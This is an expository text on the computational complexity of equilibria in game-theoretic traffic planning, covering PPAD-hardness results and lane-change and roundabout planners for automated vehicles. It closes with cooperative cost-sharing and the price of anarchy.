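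A similar walk leads to an equilibrium. Picture the players' possible strategies as a triangle cut into many tiny ones. Each corner of a tiny triangle gets one of three colours, according to the direction in which the players would want to change their strategies there. If a tiny triangle has all three colours, these directions conflict at points that are close together, so the players' wish to change must be weak and the point is nearly an equilibrium. To find such a triangle, the walk passes only through sides with one red and one green corner, which act as doors. A triangle with all three colours has one door, and every other triangle has none or two. The colouring rules leave an odd number of doors on the outer edge, so at least one walk that enters from outside must end in a triangle with all three colours.

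This argument shows that finding an equilibrium is in PPAD. It was harder to show that the problem is *PPAD-complete*, meaning that every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou published a proof for games with four or more players in 2006. Two teams independently extended it to three players, according to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). One of them, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, then proved it for two players, also in 2006.

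The original proof builds a game with many players, each of whom interacts directly with at most three others, then reduces it to a four-player game. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a two-player version in which every equilibrium simulates the End of the Line circuits gate by gate, so finding an equilibrium also finds an end of the line. The first theorem concerned approximate equilibria with exponentially small errors, because equilibria of games with three or more players may involve irrational numbers, which a computer cannot write out in full. Later proofs showed that two-player games remain hard even if the allowed error shrinks only as a power of $1/n$.

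### Continuous plans

Vehicles choose steering and acceleration from a continuous range rather than randomizing over a short list of plans. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, studied games with continuous choices. Stated in terms of costs, their assumptions are that each player's cost is convex in its own plan and that every variable lies between fixed limits. The players may also have a shared constraint, a single convex set that restricts all their plans jointly. J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that such a game always has an equilibrium.

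Papadimitriou and his co-authors proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of these games is PPAD-complete. The problem stays hard even without shared constraints, when the only constraints are bounds on individual variables, such as steering and braking limits, and every cost is a strongly convex polynomial of bounded degree. Strong convexity gives each player exactly one best response to the others' plans, which standard optimization finds quickly, so the difficulty comes from the coupling between players.

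Searching only for a local equilibrium does not make these games easier to solve, because every local equilibrium is also a full equilibrium. The costs are convex, so a player that cannot lower its cost with a small change in strategy cannot lower it with a large one either.

Traffic falls outside these assumptions. A car can pass a stopped truck on the left or on the right, but the average of the two plans runs into the truck, so the safe plans do not form a convex set. Without convexity, Rosen's theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and even one vehicle's best response can be hard to find. An algorithm that worked for every game with smooth costs would also have to solve the hard convex games, but this does not show that the games drivers play are hard.

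### Rules that react to the state

For feedback strategies, the closest result is the hardness result in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022). A *stochastic game* has a finite list of states, and the players' actions determine both the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. The hard games have only two players, who take turns, so a single player controls each state. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so everything after the tenth step carries about 0.1 per cent of the total weight. The players look for *stationary* rules, which depend on the current state but not on the time.

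Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some fixed error, it is PPAD-hard to find stationary rules that are nearly best responses from every state. For rules that need only be nearly best responses on average over the starting states, they proved hardness for an error that shrinks as the number of states grows. Hardness at a fixed error for these rules would follow from the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 proof by OpenAI of that conjecture.

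The proof builds a circuit out of states. At each state, a player chooses between two actions, and the probability of the second action represents the value on a wire. The circuit can contain loops, and the values must be consistent around each one. If the players' rules for choosing actions may change from step to step, the loops disappear, because the rule at one step depends only on the rules for later steps. A computer can then find an equilibrium by working backwards from the end of the horizon, in time polynomial in the number of states. If the players move at the same time, the same method gives a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a common signal such as a traffic light coordinates the players and none of them would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it.

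A planner that looks a few seconds ahead has a finite horizon, so the theorem does not apply to it. This is why Fisac and colleagues could solve their highway game, in which the automated car acted first at each step, without a hard equilibrium search, though the size of the grid was an obstacle.

### Approximate equilibria and the refuted hypothesis

A driver does not need an exact equilibrium. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by switching, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Deng and colleagues report that the best polynomial-time guarantee is an ε of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. These guarantees are too weak to be much use on the road. If 1 stands for the 100 seconds that the merge table assigns to a collision, two cars that each toss a fair coin crash one time in four, but neither could save more than 24 seconds by switching, so the coin tosses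 count as a 0.24-equilibrium.

For small fixed errors, the known algorithms for two players with $n$ actions take roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is about $10^{30}$ for 1,000 actions if constants are ignored. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein proved that, for some fixed error, no algorithm can do much better, provided that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time. Under the same assumption, Deng and colleagues extended this bound to every fixed error below 1, such as 0.99, in games with a large enough fixed number of players.

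Rubinstein's assumption is modelled on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for $n$ variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three of the variables. According to ETH, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is

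$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for a formula with $m$ conditions. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Anthropic followed with its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered.

The refutation affects the results on equilibria differently, depending on what each one assumed:

- **PPAD-hardness** never relied on ETH. The theorems on finite games, convex games and stationary rules are translations between problems. To conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, a reader needs only to believe that PPAD has none.
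- **Rubinstein's bound** assumes the variant for End of the Line, usually called ETH for PPAD. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states it as a running time of $2^{\widetilde\Omega(M)}$, where $M$ is the length of the input and the tilde allows for logarithmic factors. A computer can write End of the Line as a 3-SAT formula of size proportional to $M$, so the new algorithm does apply to it. But it lowers the exponent by less than a factor of $\log M$, and the tilde already permits that, as Deng and colleagues point out.
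- **The bound of Braverman, Ko and Weinstein** (2015) did assume ETH itself. It concerns a more demanding task, finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best available. Its proof as published now starts from a false premise.

A weaker form of the last bound probably survives. The proof by Braverman and colleagues turns a formula with $n$ variables into a game with roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ actions, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the game would solve 3-SAT in about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, far fewer than the new algorithms need. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which still rules out an algorithm that fast, and shows that many lower bounds carry over with slightly smaller exponents. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity,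 Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is false.

The refutation will not make any planner faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this family can gain anything below about $2^{6000}$ variables, far more than the around $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

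### From hard games to real roads

Chiu and colleagues call global Nash equilibria intractable for games with general dynamics and objectives, and look for local ones instead. The theorems support that claim for general games, but they describe the worst case as games grow and put no lower limit on the time needed for a three-car merge. Le Cleac'h and colleagues solved such a merge in 90 milliseconds, with a method whose running time grows polynomially with the number of players. The method searches for plans that satisfy first-order conditions, and is only guaranteed to converge if its initial guess is close enough. A solver can be fast on merges and still fail on games designed to be hard.

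Traffic games are not necessarily easy to solve just because each car interacts with only a few neighbours. Rubinstein proved that finding an equilibrium to within a small fixed error is PPAD-hard even in games where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours, and payoffs add up over pairs. A junction where each car goes or waits, and is penalised for conflicts with its neighbours, has a similar structure. But the hard games can use any payoffs, whereas two cars about to collide both want to avoid it. None of these proofs builds its hard game out of vehicles, so they don't establish whether traffic games are hard or easy.

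### Counting passing orders

Driving also has a combinatorial difficulty. $N$ cars can pass through one conflict point in $N!$ orders, or 24 for four cars and 40,320 for eight. In the merge, the two orders are the two pure-strategy equilibria. With more cars, many of the orders can be equilibria, because a car that alone tried to go before its turn would crash.

A planner may instead decide for each pair of cars which one goes first. Eight cars form 28 pairs, which gives $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, combinations. Only 40,320 of them are possible orders through a single point. The others contain cycles, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. When the paths cross at several different points, cars can still follow some of these cycles. In this example, all three cars can proceed if each reaches the crossing where it has priority before the one where it must yield, but they wait for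 ever if each first reaches the crossing where it must yield.

If a computer needs one millisecond to plan the motion for a given order, trying every order in which eight cars can pass one point would take 40 seconds. Trying every combination of which car goes first in each pair would take about three days. Both are too slow for driving.

But a large number of possible orderings does not prove that a problem is hard. Eight numbers also have 40,320 orderings, and a computer can sort them with fewer than 20 comparisons. A first-come, first-served rule gives one passing order immediately, and that order is an equilibrium if no vehicle gains by leaving the queue. Finding the order with the least total delay takes more work, but planners that represent the orders with integer variables can often rule out large groups of them at once.

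## Splitting the game by lane decisions and re-solving it over a moving horizon (2014 to 2024)

Lanes add more discrete choices to the passing orders, since a planner cannot average two lanes. Once the planner has chosen every car's lanes, it only has to decide how hard each car accelerates or brakes, a smooth problem that suits Pontryagin's conditions. Wang, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *Game theoretic approach for predictive lane-changing and car-following control*, used this split to build a controller for automated cars.

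### Lanes first, accelerations second

In their method a car's plan consists of a sequence of desired lanes over the horizon and an acceleration at each moment. A single cost scores both parts. A car that chose its lanes separately might decide to overtake and only then discover that it had to brake hard to fit into the gap. The controller works in a cycle:

1. List the lane sequences that each car could follow over the horizon.
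2. Fix one sequence for each car, which leaves a subproblem in which only the accelerations are free.
3. Solve each subproblem with an iterative algorithm based on Pontryagin's principle.
4. Compare the costs and keep the best combination.
5. Carry out the first step, measure the traffic again and start over.

The cars affect one another through a cost that penalizes undesirable future situations. The following year, *Optimal lane change times and accelerations of autonomous and connected vehicles* (Wang, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2016) presented a version in which the cost combines safety, efficiency and comfort, and each car chooses when to change lanes.

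A simplified cost shows how a subproblem of this type works. Suppose a car drives at speed $v$, a distance $s$ behind its leader. It pays $\tfrac12a^2$ for its acceleration $a$ (comfort), $\tfrac12w(v_0-v)^2$ for missing its desired speed $v_0$ (efficiency), and $S(s)$ for closeness (safety), where $S$ rises as the gap shrinks. If the car takes its leader's motion as given, Pontryagin's conditions become

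$$a=-\lambda_v,\qquad \dot\lambda_s=-S'(s),\qquad \dot\lambda_v=w(v_0-v)+\lambda_s,$$

with both costates equal to zero at the end of the horizon. On a clear road $\lambda_s$ is zero, and a car below its desired speed has a negative $\lambda_v$, so it accelerates. When the gap ahead is small, $\lambda_s$ is negative. That raises $\lambda_v$, and the car eases off.

Algorithms for solving such conditions typically start from a guess of the costates and simulate the cars forward with the accelerations it implies. They then compute new costates backwards from the end, mix them with the old ones, and repeat until the costates stop changing. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of time steps.

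Fixing the lanes simplifies these equations because it determines when each car gets a new leader. If the ramp car changes lanes at step 4, the safety charge links it to the cars in its new lane from then on. But the lane plan does not always determine which car ends up in front. The ramp car may enter ahead of or behind the main-road car, depending on how both accelerate during the first four steps. One subproblem can therefore have two separate good solutions, and an algorithm that improves an initial guess may miss the better one.

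In the numerical examples, the controller overtook strategically, merged cooperatively and selected a safe gap, while meeting the requirements for safety and comfort. A car behind a slow truck gains nothing from changing lane in the first second and is penalized for the manoeuvre immediately, so overtaking is worthwhile only if the horizon includes the later seconds in which the car drives faster. The tactical planner of Fisac and colleagues failed to overtake for a similar reason when it had no strategic value to guide it. The examples are simulations, so they show that the cost function can produce these manoeuvres but not how real drivers would respond.

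If the cars cooperate, the planner can simply choose the best combination by comparing one total for each. If each car minimizes its own cost, the costs form a table like the one for the merge, with a row for each lane plan of the ramp car and a column for each lane plan of the main-road car. The planner then needs a cell where neither car could lower its cost by changing only its own lane plan, and there may not be one. In the method of Wang and colleagues, each controlled car decides based on how it expects the others to behave. If a car treats the others' expected lane plans as fixed, it has to compare only its own.

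### Counting the subproblems

Suppose each car may move one lane to the left at most once over a ten-step horizon. It can do so at any step or not at all, so it has 11 options. Two cars have $11^2=121$ combinations and four have 14,641. In general, $N$ cars and $T$ steps give $(T+1)^N$ combinations, each of which is a subproblem.

The number of lane-decision sequences grows quickly when cars have more choices at each step. A car that may go left, stay or go right at each of 10 steps has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ sequences. If it starts in the middle of three lanes, 8,119 of these keep it on the road.

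| What each car may do in ten steps | One car | Two cars | Four cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left at most once | 11 | 121 | 14,641 |
| Move left or right, at most once | 21 | 441 | 194,481 |
| Choose left, stay or right at every step, on three lanes | 8,119 | 66 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Choose left, stay or right at every step, with no limit on lanes | 59,049 | 3.5 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

At one millisecond per subproblem, a computer would need 0.12 seconds for the 121 combinations and 15 seconds for the 14,641. Without a limit on lane changes, a three-lane road would require 18 hours for two cars and about 138,000 years for four. Most of the extra sequences weave back and forth between lanes, so limiting the number of lane changes removes them and makes the plan only slightly worse. The limit is less effective against growth in the number of cars, because each additional car still multiplies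 the total by 11.

Each subproblem also takes longer than a simple evaluation because it needs many forward and backward passes. Meng Wang, first author of the 2015 paper, later wrote with Andres Ladino that the method's computational load made real-time use "a daunting task".

### A merge on a small grid of lane-change times

*A Dynamic Game Formulation for Cooperative Lane Change Strategies at Highway Merges* (Ladino and Wang, 2020) reduces computation by removing acceleration from the optimization. A fixed rule sets each car's speed, and the planner chooses only whether and when each car changes lane. Evaluating each combination of lane-change times then requires one forward simulation. The planner passes the chosen times to a lower-level controller, which carries out the movement.

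With $\Delta t$ for the length of a time step and $\ell$ for the car directly ahead, the position $p_i$ of car $i$ and its gap $s_i$ to the car ahead evolve as

$$p_{i,k+1}=p_{i,k}+v_{i,k}\,\Delta t,\qquad s_{i,k+1}=s_{i,k}+(v_{\ell,k}-v_{i,k})\,\Delta t .$$

The rule for the speed adds a pull towards the car's desired speed $v_{0,i}$ and a pull towards the leader's speed, with constants $c_0$ and $c_\ell$:

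$$v_{i,k+1}-v_{i,k}=c_0\,(v_{0,i}-v_{i,k})+c_\ell\,(v_{\ell,k}-v_{i,k}).$$

The formula in the paper has only $v_{i,k+1}$ on the left, which would stop a car already driving at its desired speed behind an equally fast leader. The version with the change in speed on the left matches the behaviour of the simulated cars, so the printed formula probably contains a notation error.

The lane number changes by $\delta_{i,k}$, which is 1 if the car moves left and 0 otherwise, and each car may move at most once within the horizon. Speed and acceleration are limited, and the gap must satisfy $s_i\ge v_i\,t_{\min}+s_0$, where $t_{\min}$ is a minimum time gap and $s_0$ a minimum spacing. Each car incurs the following penalties at each step.

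| What the car pays for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each metre per second of difference from its desired speed | 0.2 |
| Each metre per second of difference from its leader's speed | 0.2 |
| Each metre per second by which its speed changes in the step | 0.5 |
| Each lane between it and its desired lane | 5 |
| A lane change | 5 |
| Each metre left to the end of the merging lane (ramp car) | 0.05 |

The lane penalty for one step in the wrong lane equals the penalty for one step at 25 metres per second below the desired speed. Ladino and Wang intended the last penalty to grow as the ramp car runs out of lane, but their formula makes it shrink as the remaining distance shrinks. As written, it rewards driving forward and adds no urgency near the end of the lane.

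The planner uses an alternating search to minimize the sum of the two interacting cars' costs. It starts with no lane changes, fixes one car's plan, tries every lane-change time for the other and keeps the best, then swaps the cars. It stops when the costs no longer improve. Ladino and Wang call this a heuristic and expect it to scale poorly to long horizons.

Their example has three cars. Vehicles 1 and 2 drive at 30 metres per second in the right-hand lane of the main road, with vehicle 2 following 50 metres behind. Vehicle 3 is on the acceleration lane at 25 metres per second, 5 metres ahead of vehicle 2. All three want to drive at 30 metres per second in the right-hand main lane, and vehicle 2 can make room by moving one lane to the left. The minimum time gap is half a second. Braking is limited to 5 metres per second squared and acceleration to 2.

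Only vehicles 2 and 3 have a decision to make, so the total cost depends on their two lane-change times and ranges from about 300 to about 350. Vehicle 3 prefers to merge immediately, with vehicle 2 moving left at once, but this adds about 50 to vehicle 2's cost for being out of its lane, equivalent to ten steps at 5 each. The total cost is lowest when vehicle 2 stays in its lane and passes, and vehicle 3 waits and merges behind it after seven seconds.

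The wait follows from the model's rules. Vehicle 2 has to gain 5 metres to draw level with vehicle 3, which then needs at least 12.5 metres of space to keep the half-second time gap at 25 metres per second. With a speed difference of 5 metres per second, gaining these 17.5 metres takes at least 3.5 seconds. It takes longer in practice because vehicle 3 speeds up towards 30 metres per second as vehicle 2 passes.

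The lane charge explains most of the choice between the two plans. Waiting seven steps in the wrong lane adds about 35 to vehicle 3's cost, less than the 50 that the courtesy move adds to vehicle 2's. A longer horizon would raise the cost of the courtesy move, because vehicle 2 cannot move back within the horizon, but it would not change the cost of waiting.

Many cooperative merging systems follow a first-in, first-out rule, which here would let vehicle 3 go first because it is slightly ahead. Ladino and Wang point out that this plan is best for vehicle 3 but not for the group.

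Ladino and Wang (2021), in *Game theoretic lane change strategy for cooperative vehicles under perfect information*, added a case in which vehicle 3 starts 15 metres ahead of vehicle 2. Passing is no longer safe, and the total cost is lowest when both cars move left immediately. Vehicle 2 incurs the cost of leaving its lane so that vehicle 3 can merge. Parts of the cost surface are blank because some pairs of lane-change times would break the safety rules.

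The alternating search could miss this plan because neither car can reach it by moving alone. The search starts with no lane changes, and vehicle 2 gains nothing by leaving its lane while vehicle 3 stays on the ramp. At 30 metres per second, vehicle 2 needs a gap of 15 metres plus the minimum spacing, so vehicle 3 cannot merge immediately while vehicle 2 stays in its lane. For two cars and a short horizon, the planner can avoid this problem by computing the whole surface, but that takes a lot of computation as cars are added.

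Ladino and Wang conclude that the discrete model greatly reduces the computing load, although they give no computing times. They leave larger groups of cars to later work. They also assume that every car knows the others' cost functions and dynamics exactly, and that the cars' clocks are synchronized.

### Fixing the order instead of the lane-change time

Two lane-change times that differ by a tenth of a second usually lead to nearly the same manoeuvre, but a planner that lists times treats them as separate candidates. In *Tactical Game-theoretic Decision-making with Homotopy Class Constraints*, Khayyat, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) instead grouped joint plans into *homotopy classes*. In topology, two paths with the same ends belong to the same class if one can bend continuously into the other without crossing an obstacle. Khayyat and colleagues adapted this idea to moving cars by placing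 two joint plans in the same class if every pair of cars enters its shared stretch of road in the same order.

Each car follows a fixed path and controls only its progress $s_i$ along it. Two cars have a *conflict region* where the areas their bodies sweep out overlap. On a graph of car 1's progress against car 2's, the positions in which they would collide form a block in the middle. A joint plan is a curve that has to go around this block, on one side if car 1 goes first and on the other if car 2 does.

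Straight lines bound the block, so staying outside it means satisfying at least one linear condition at every step. If car 1 goes first, one of these must hold:

- **A:** car 2 has not yet reached the conflict region.
- **B:** car 2 is far enough behind car 1.
- **C:** car 1 has already left the conflict region.

Conditions D, E and F are the same with the cars exchanged. A *binary variable*, which can only be 0 or 1, switches each condition on or off at each step $k$, and a further binary variable $h$ records the order, with 0 if car 1 goes first and 1 if car 2 does:

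$$\sigma^A_k+\sigma^B_k+\sigma^C_k=1-h,\qquad \sigma^D_k+\sigma^E_k+\sigma^F_k=h .$$

Choosing $h$ therefore rules out half of the conditions for the pair at every step of the horizon. Khayyat and colleagues also require the condition chosen at step $k$ to hold at step $k-1$, so that the cars cannot cut through a corner of the block between steps.

The cost of car $i$ depends only on its own motion:

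$$J_i=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}P_i\,a_{i,k}^2-r_i\,(s_{i,T}-s_{i,0}).$$

Each car's cost function penalizes acceleration and rewards progress. The planner minimizes the sum of these costs over all the cars. The result is a Nash equilibrium because a car that changed its plan alone would change only its own cost. If it could lower that cost without a collision, it would also lower the sum, which is already at its minimum.

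A *mixed-integer quadratic program* has a quadratic cost, linear constraints and some binary variables. Standard software solves it by *branch and bound*, which splits the problem on the value of a binary variable, computes a lower bound on the cost of each branch, and discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the cost of a plan already found. When no branches remain, the best plan found is the global optimum.

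#### Four cars in a roundabout

Khayyat and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a roundabout in Germany, with paths from four human-driven cars in the rounD dataset of drone recordings. The cars started at 1 to 3 metres per second, and the planner looked 3.5 seconds ahead in 35 steps. Four pairs of cars had conflicting paths, which gives $2^4=16$ combinations of orders, and the planner ran each one through the whole scene.

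Two of the 16 ended in deadlock because they required car 1 to go before car 2, car 2 before car 3 and car 3 before car 1. The other 14 took between 10.4 and 31.3 seconds to clear the roundabout. In the slowest, car 4 spent 21.7 seconds waiting near the entry, compared with 0.4 seconds in the fastest.

The fastest combination also contains a cycle, in which car 2 goes before car 1, car 1 before car 3, and car 3 before car 2. No car gets stuck, because the three cars reach their crossings in a workable order. A planner that tried only the 24 ways of putting the cars in a single queue would have missed this plan.

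The slowest combination shows why a planner should compare the orders before accepting a plan. Letting car 4 go before car 2 cuts car 4's time in the roundabout from 26 seconds to 2.3 seconds and changes each of the other three cars' times by at most 0.1 seconds. Because car 4 could gain this much from a different order, the best plan for a given order is not necessarily an equilibrium once the cars are free to change the order.

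When the software chose the order itself, it found the fastest combination, and the whole run took 4.6 seconds of computing on a laptop. Assuming it replanned every 0.1 seconds, it averaged about 44 milliseconds per plan. Running the 14 workable combinations one after another took about 102 seconds. Without the order variables, the software reached practically the same plan in 15.8 seconds. The order variables make the search faster because they tie together up to 840 switches that would otherwise be independent from one step to the next.

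Khayyat and colleagues describe the gain as roughly fivefold, which matches the 3.3 seconds the software needed when given the best order in advance. When it also had to find the order, the gain in this roundabout was 3.4-fold.

#### What the guarantee depends on

Several simplifications let the software find the model's global optimum. Cars follow their paths exactly, so the planner cannot swerve around an obstacle or choose another lane. The model treats each car as a point whose acceleration changes its speed, which keeps the dynamics linear. Every cost is a convex quadratic function of the car's own motion. The argument that minimizing the sum of the cars' costs gives an equilibrium could fail if there were a cost for being close to other cars, and it would fail for a racing driver who wants to slow down an opponent.

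The guarantee also covers only 3.5 seconds at a time. When the software chose the order freely, the total time was the same as in the run with the best order fixed, but the trajectories differed slightly. Khayyat and colleagues attribute this difference to the finite horizon. In a longer queue, the order that is best over the next 3.5 seconds may not be best for the whole trip.

Finding the global optimum can also help cars agree when each computes its own plan. Two cars that search for local equilibria may find different ones, as in the merge where both go. Khayyat and colleagues argue that cars which each find the global optimum will agree, except in rare cases of exact symmetry. This holds only if the cars use the same costs for everyone. In the merge table, the sum is 3 if the ramp car goes first and 5 if the main-road car does, so a ramp car using these costs would go. If the main-road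 car's software assumed that waiting would delay the ramp car by only two seconds, it would compute a sum of 2 for going first, and both cars would go.

### Exact for a total cost, approximate for rivals

Splitting a problem into discrete and continuous parts loses nothing if the cars minimize a single total $J$. For lane plans or orders $\sigma$ and accelerations $a$,

$$\min_{\sigma,\,a}J(\sigma,a)=\min_{\sigma}\Bigl[\min_a J(\sigma,a)\Bigr].$$

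The planner may solve the inner problem for each $\sigma$ and then compare the results. The answer is exact if the list of $\sigma$ is complete and the planner solves every inner problem to its global optimum. Khayyat and colleagues satisfy both conditions within their model. Ladino and Wang list only plans with a single lane change, and they restrict each car to the trajectories that their speed rule can produce. Pontryagin's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, so the algorithm of Wang and colleagues may settle on a local optimum within a subproblem.

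When cars have separate costs, the identity fails and the split changes the game. Each cell in a table of lane plans contains the accelerations that the cars would choose for those lanes. If the ramp car compares merging at step 2 with merging at step 7, the main-road car brakes in the first cell and keeps its speed in the second, so the ramp car's choice of when to merge affects whether the other car brakes. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, the ramp car would have to assume that the main-road car's accelerations stayed the same. A cell that neither car would leave is an equilibrium of a game in which both cars announce their lanes before choosing their accelerations, but it need not be an equilibrium of the original game.

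The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of cars. With lane-change times, each additional car multiplies it by $T+1$. With orders, the number is $2^n$ for $n$ conflicting pairs, so a seventh car whose path crosses those of the other six multiplies it by $2^6 = 64$. Branch and bound usually discards most of the combinations but isn't guaranteed to. The roundabout had only four cars.

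Khayyat and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the number of combinations. If three or more cars share a single conflict region, their pairwise orders are not independent, so fewer variables could describe them. A planner could also fix some orders by rule before the search starts, for example by letting an ambulance go first. Each fixed order halves the number of combinations, but the resulting plan is the best only among those that follow the rule.

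## Adding the objectives together: from competing to cooperating vehicles (from 2014)

Cars that exchange messages can agree to minimize one total cost, and then a single optimization problem replaces the $N$ coupled ones of the Nash game. Meng Wang's group in Delft took this step in two papers on driver assistance, a year before their lane-changing controller. *Rolling horizon control framework for driver assistance systems. Part I* (Wang, Daamen and colleagues, 2014) uses MPC to choose a car's accelerations. Each controlled car still minimizes its own cost and takes the predicted motion of the others as given. The usual cruise-control rule, which holds a constant time gap to the car ahead, follows from this framework. In one simulation, adding fuel use to the cost cut the fuel the car burned while accelerating by 18 per cent.

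In *Rolling horizon control framework for driver assistance systems. Part II* (2014), the same team let the equipped cars in a column minimize a joint objective. The change to the equations is small. Take the car-following cost from the lane-change subproblems, with $\tfrac12a_i^2$ for acceleration, $\tfrac12w(v_0-v_i)^2$ for speed and $S(s_i)$ for a short gap to the car ahead. Number the cars from the front, so that car $i+1$ follows car $i$. If the cars minimize the sum of these costs, Pontryagin's conditions are

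$$a_i=-\lambda^v_i,\qquad \dot\lambda^s_i=-S'(s_i),\qquad \dot\lambda^v_i=w(v_0-v_i)+\lambda^s_i-\lambda^s_{i+1}.$$

The last term, $-\lambda^s_{i+1}$, measures how much the car behind would gain from a wider gap. It is missing when each car minimizes only its own cost. When the car behind is close, the term lowers $\lambda^v_i$, so car $i$ brakes more gently or pulls away sooner.

Wang and colleagues simulated a column of 11 vehicles with both kinds of controller. With a carefully chosen cost function, the cooperating cars slowed more smoothly and accelerated more responsively, which is consistent with the extra term in their objective. The last equipped car can cooperate even with a human driver behind it by predicting that driver's reaction, and the prediction can be imperfect. Wang and colleagues' 2015 controller applied the same choice of objective to lane changes.

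### What a single objective simplifies

Summing the vehicles' costs gives a problem with one Hamiltonian and one vector of costates. If the cars move independently, this problem has as many equations as an open-loop Nash equilibrium, so in traffic the simplification comes from something other than having fewer equations.

With one objective, a solver can compare any two sets of plans by their totals and reject every step that raises the total. A Nash game has no such test, because a change that helps one car may hurt another. The group also acts as a single decision-maker, so open-loop and feedback solutions coincide again unless something unforeseen happens.

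### Two cars and a ten-metre gap

Suppose two cars must open a gap of 10 metres for a third. They brake and give up $x$ and $y$ metres. Each pays the square of what it gives up, plus the square of whatever is still missing from the gap:

$$J_1=x^2+(10-x-y)^2,\qquad J_2=y^2+(10-x-y)^2 .$$

If each car minimizes its own cost, setting the derivative of $J_1$ with respect to $x$ to zero gives $x=10-x-y$, and the other car's condition gives $y=10-x-y$. Both hold at $x=y=3.33$. Each car then has a cost of 22.2, and the gap is 3.33 metres too short.

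If the cars minimize $J_1+J_2$, the shortfall counts twice because it appears in both objectives. The condition becomes $x=2(10-x-y)$, which gives $x=y=4$ and $J_1=J_2=20$.

| | Car 1 gives up | Car 2 gives up | Cost of car 1 | Cost of car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3.33 m | 3.33 m | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Joint optimum | 4 m | 4 m | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Car 1 defects | 3 m | 4 m | 18 | 25 | 43 |

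Cooperation lowers the total cost and, in this symmetric case, each car's own cost. This is because every metre one car gives up also helps the other, and a car that minimizes only its own cost doesn't account for that benefit.

Each car can lower its own cost by deviating from the joint optimum. If car 2 gives up 4 metres, car 1 does best by giving up only 3, which lowers its cost from 20 to 18 and raises car 2's to 25. Car 2's best reply is 3.5 metres, car 1's reply to that is 3.25, and the replies converge back to 3.33. To stay at 4, the cars need a commitment that both can rely on, which requires communication and a way to enforce it. A single operator who bears both cars' costs has no reason to deviate.

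*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) estimated payoff tables from recorded trajectories and found this structure in some real lane changes. These were social dilemmas, in which each driver gains by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. When the paper simulated repeated encounters with these payoffs, cooperation rose over time among both human-driven and automated vehicles. That offers some hope for norms of courtesy, but two particular drivers seldom meet twice on a highway, so neither can count on the other to return a favor.

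### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For the two cars it is $44.4/40$, or 1.11. It rises if more cars share the same 10-metre task under the same costs. With $N$ cars the ratio is

$$\frac{2\,(1+N^2)}{(1+N)^2},$$

which is 1.51 for six cars and approaches 2 as $N$ grows.

The best-known bound concerns route choice. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and each needs an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. The ratio of these times is 4/3, which *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) gives as the upper limit for every network in which delays grow linearly with traffic.

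That limit doesn't apply to a merge. In the merge table the lowest sum is 3, with the ramp car first. The equilibrium in which the main-road car goes first has a sum of 5, and the one in which both cars randomize has an expected sum of 9.9, so the price of anarchy is 3.3. But the best equilibrium also has a sum of 3, so the ratio of its sum to the lowest sum, called the *price of stability*, is exactly 1. If the two cars can agree to play that equilibrium, being selfish doesn't raise their sum.

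Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, prove a bound of this second kind. In their model, each car follows a rule based only on its own state and is penalized for being close to each of the other cars. Their method selects one equilibrium by minimizing a single auxiliary function. If the penalties are symmetric, meaning any two cars weigh their closeness equally, the cost of the selected equilibrium is at most twice that of the fully cooperative optimum. Greater asymmetry can weaken this guarantee. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound.

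### Weights, and who pays

A plain sum is one choice among many. With a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the cars can minimize

$$\alpha J_1+(1-\alpha)J_2 .$$

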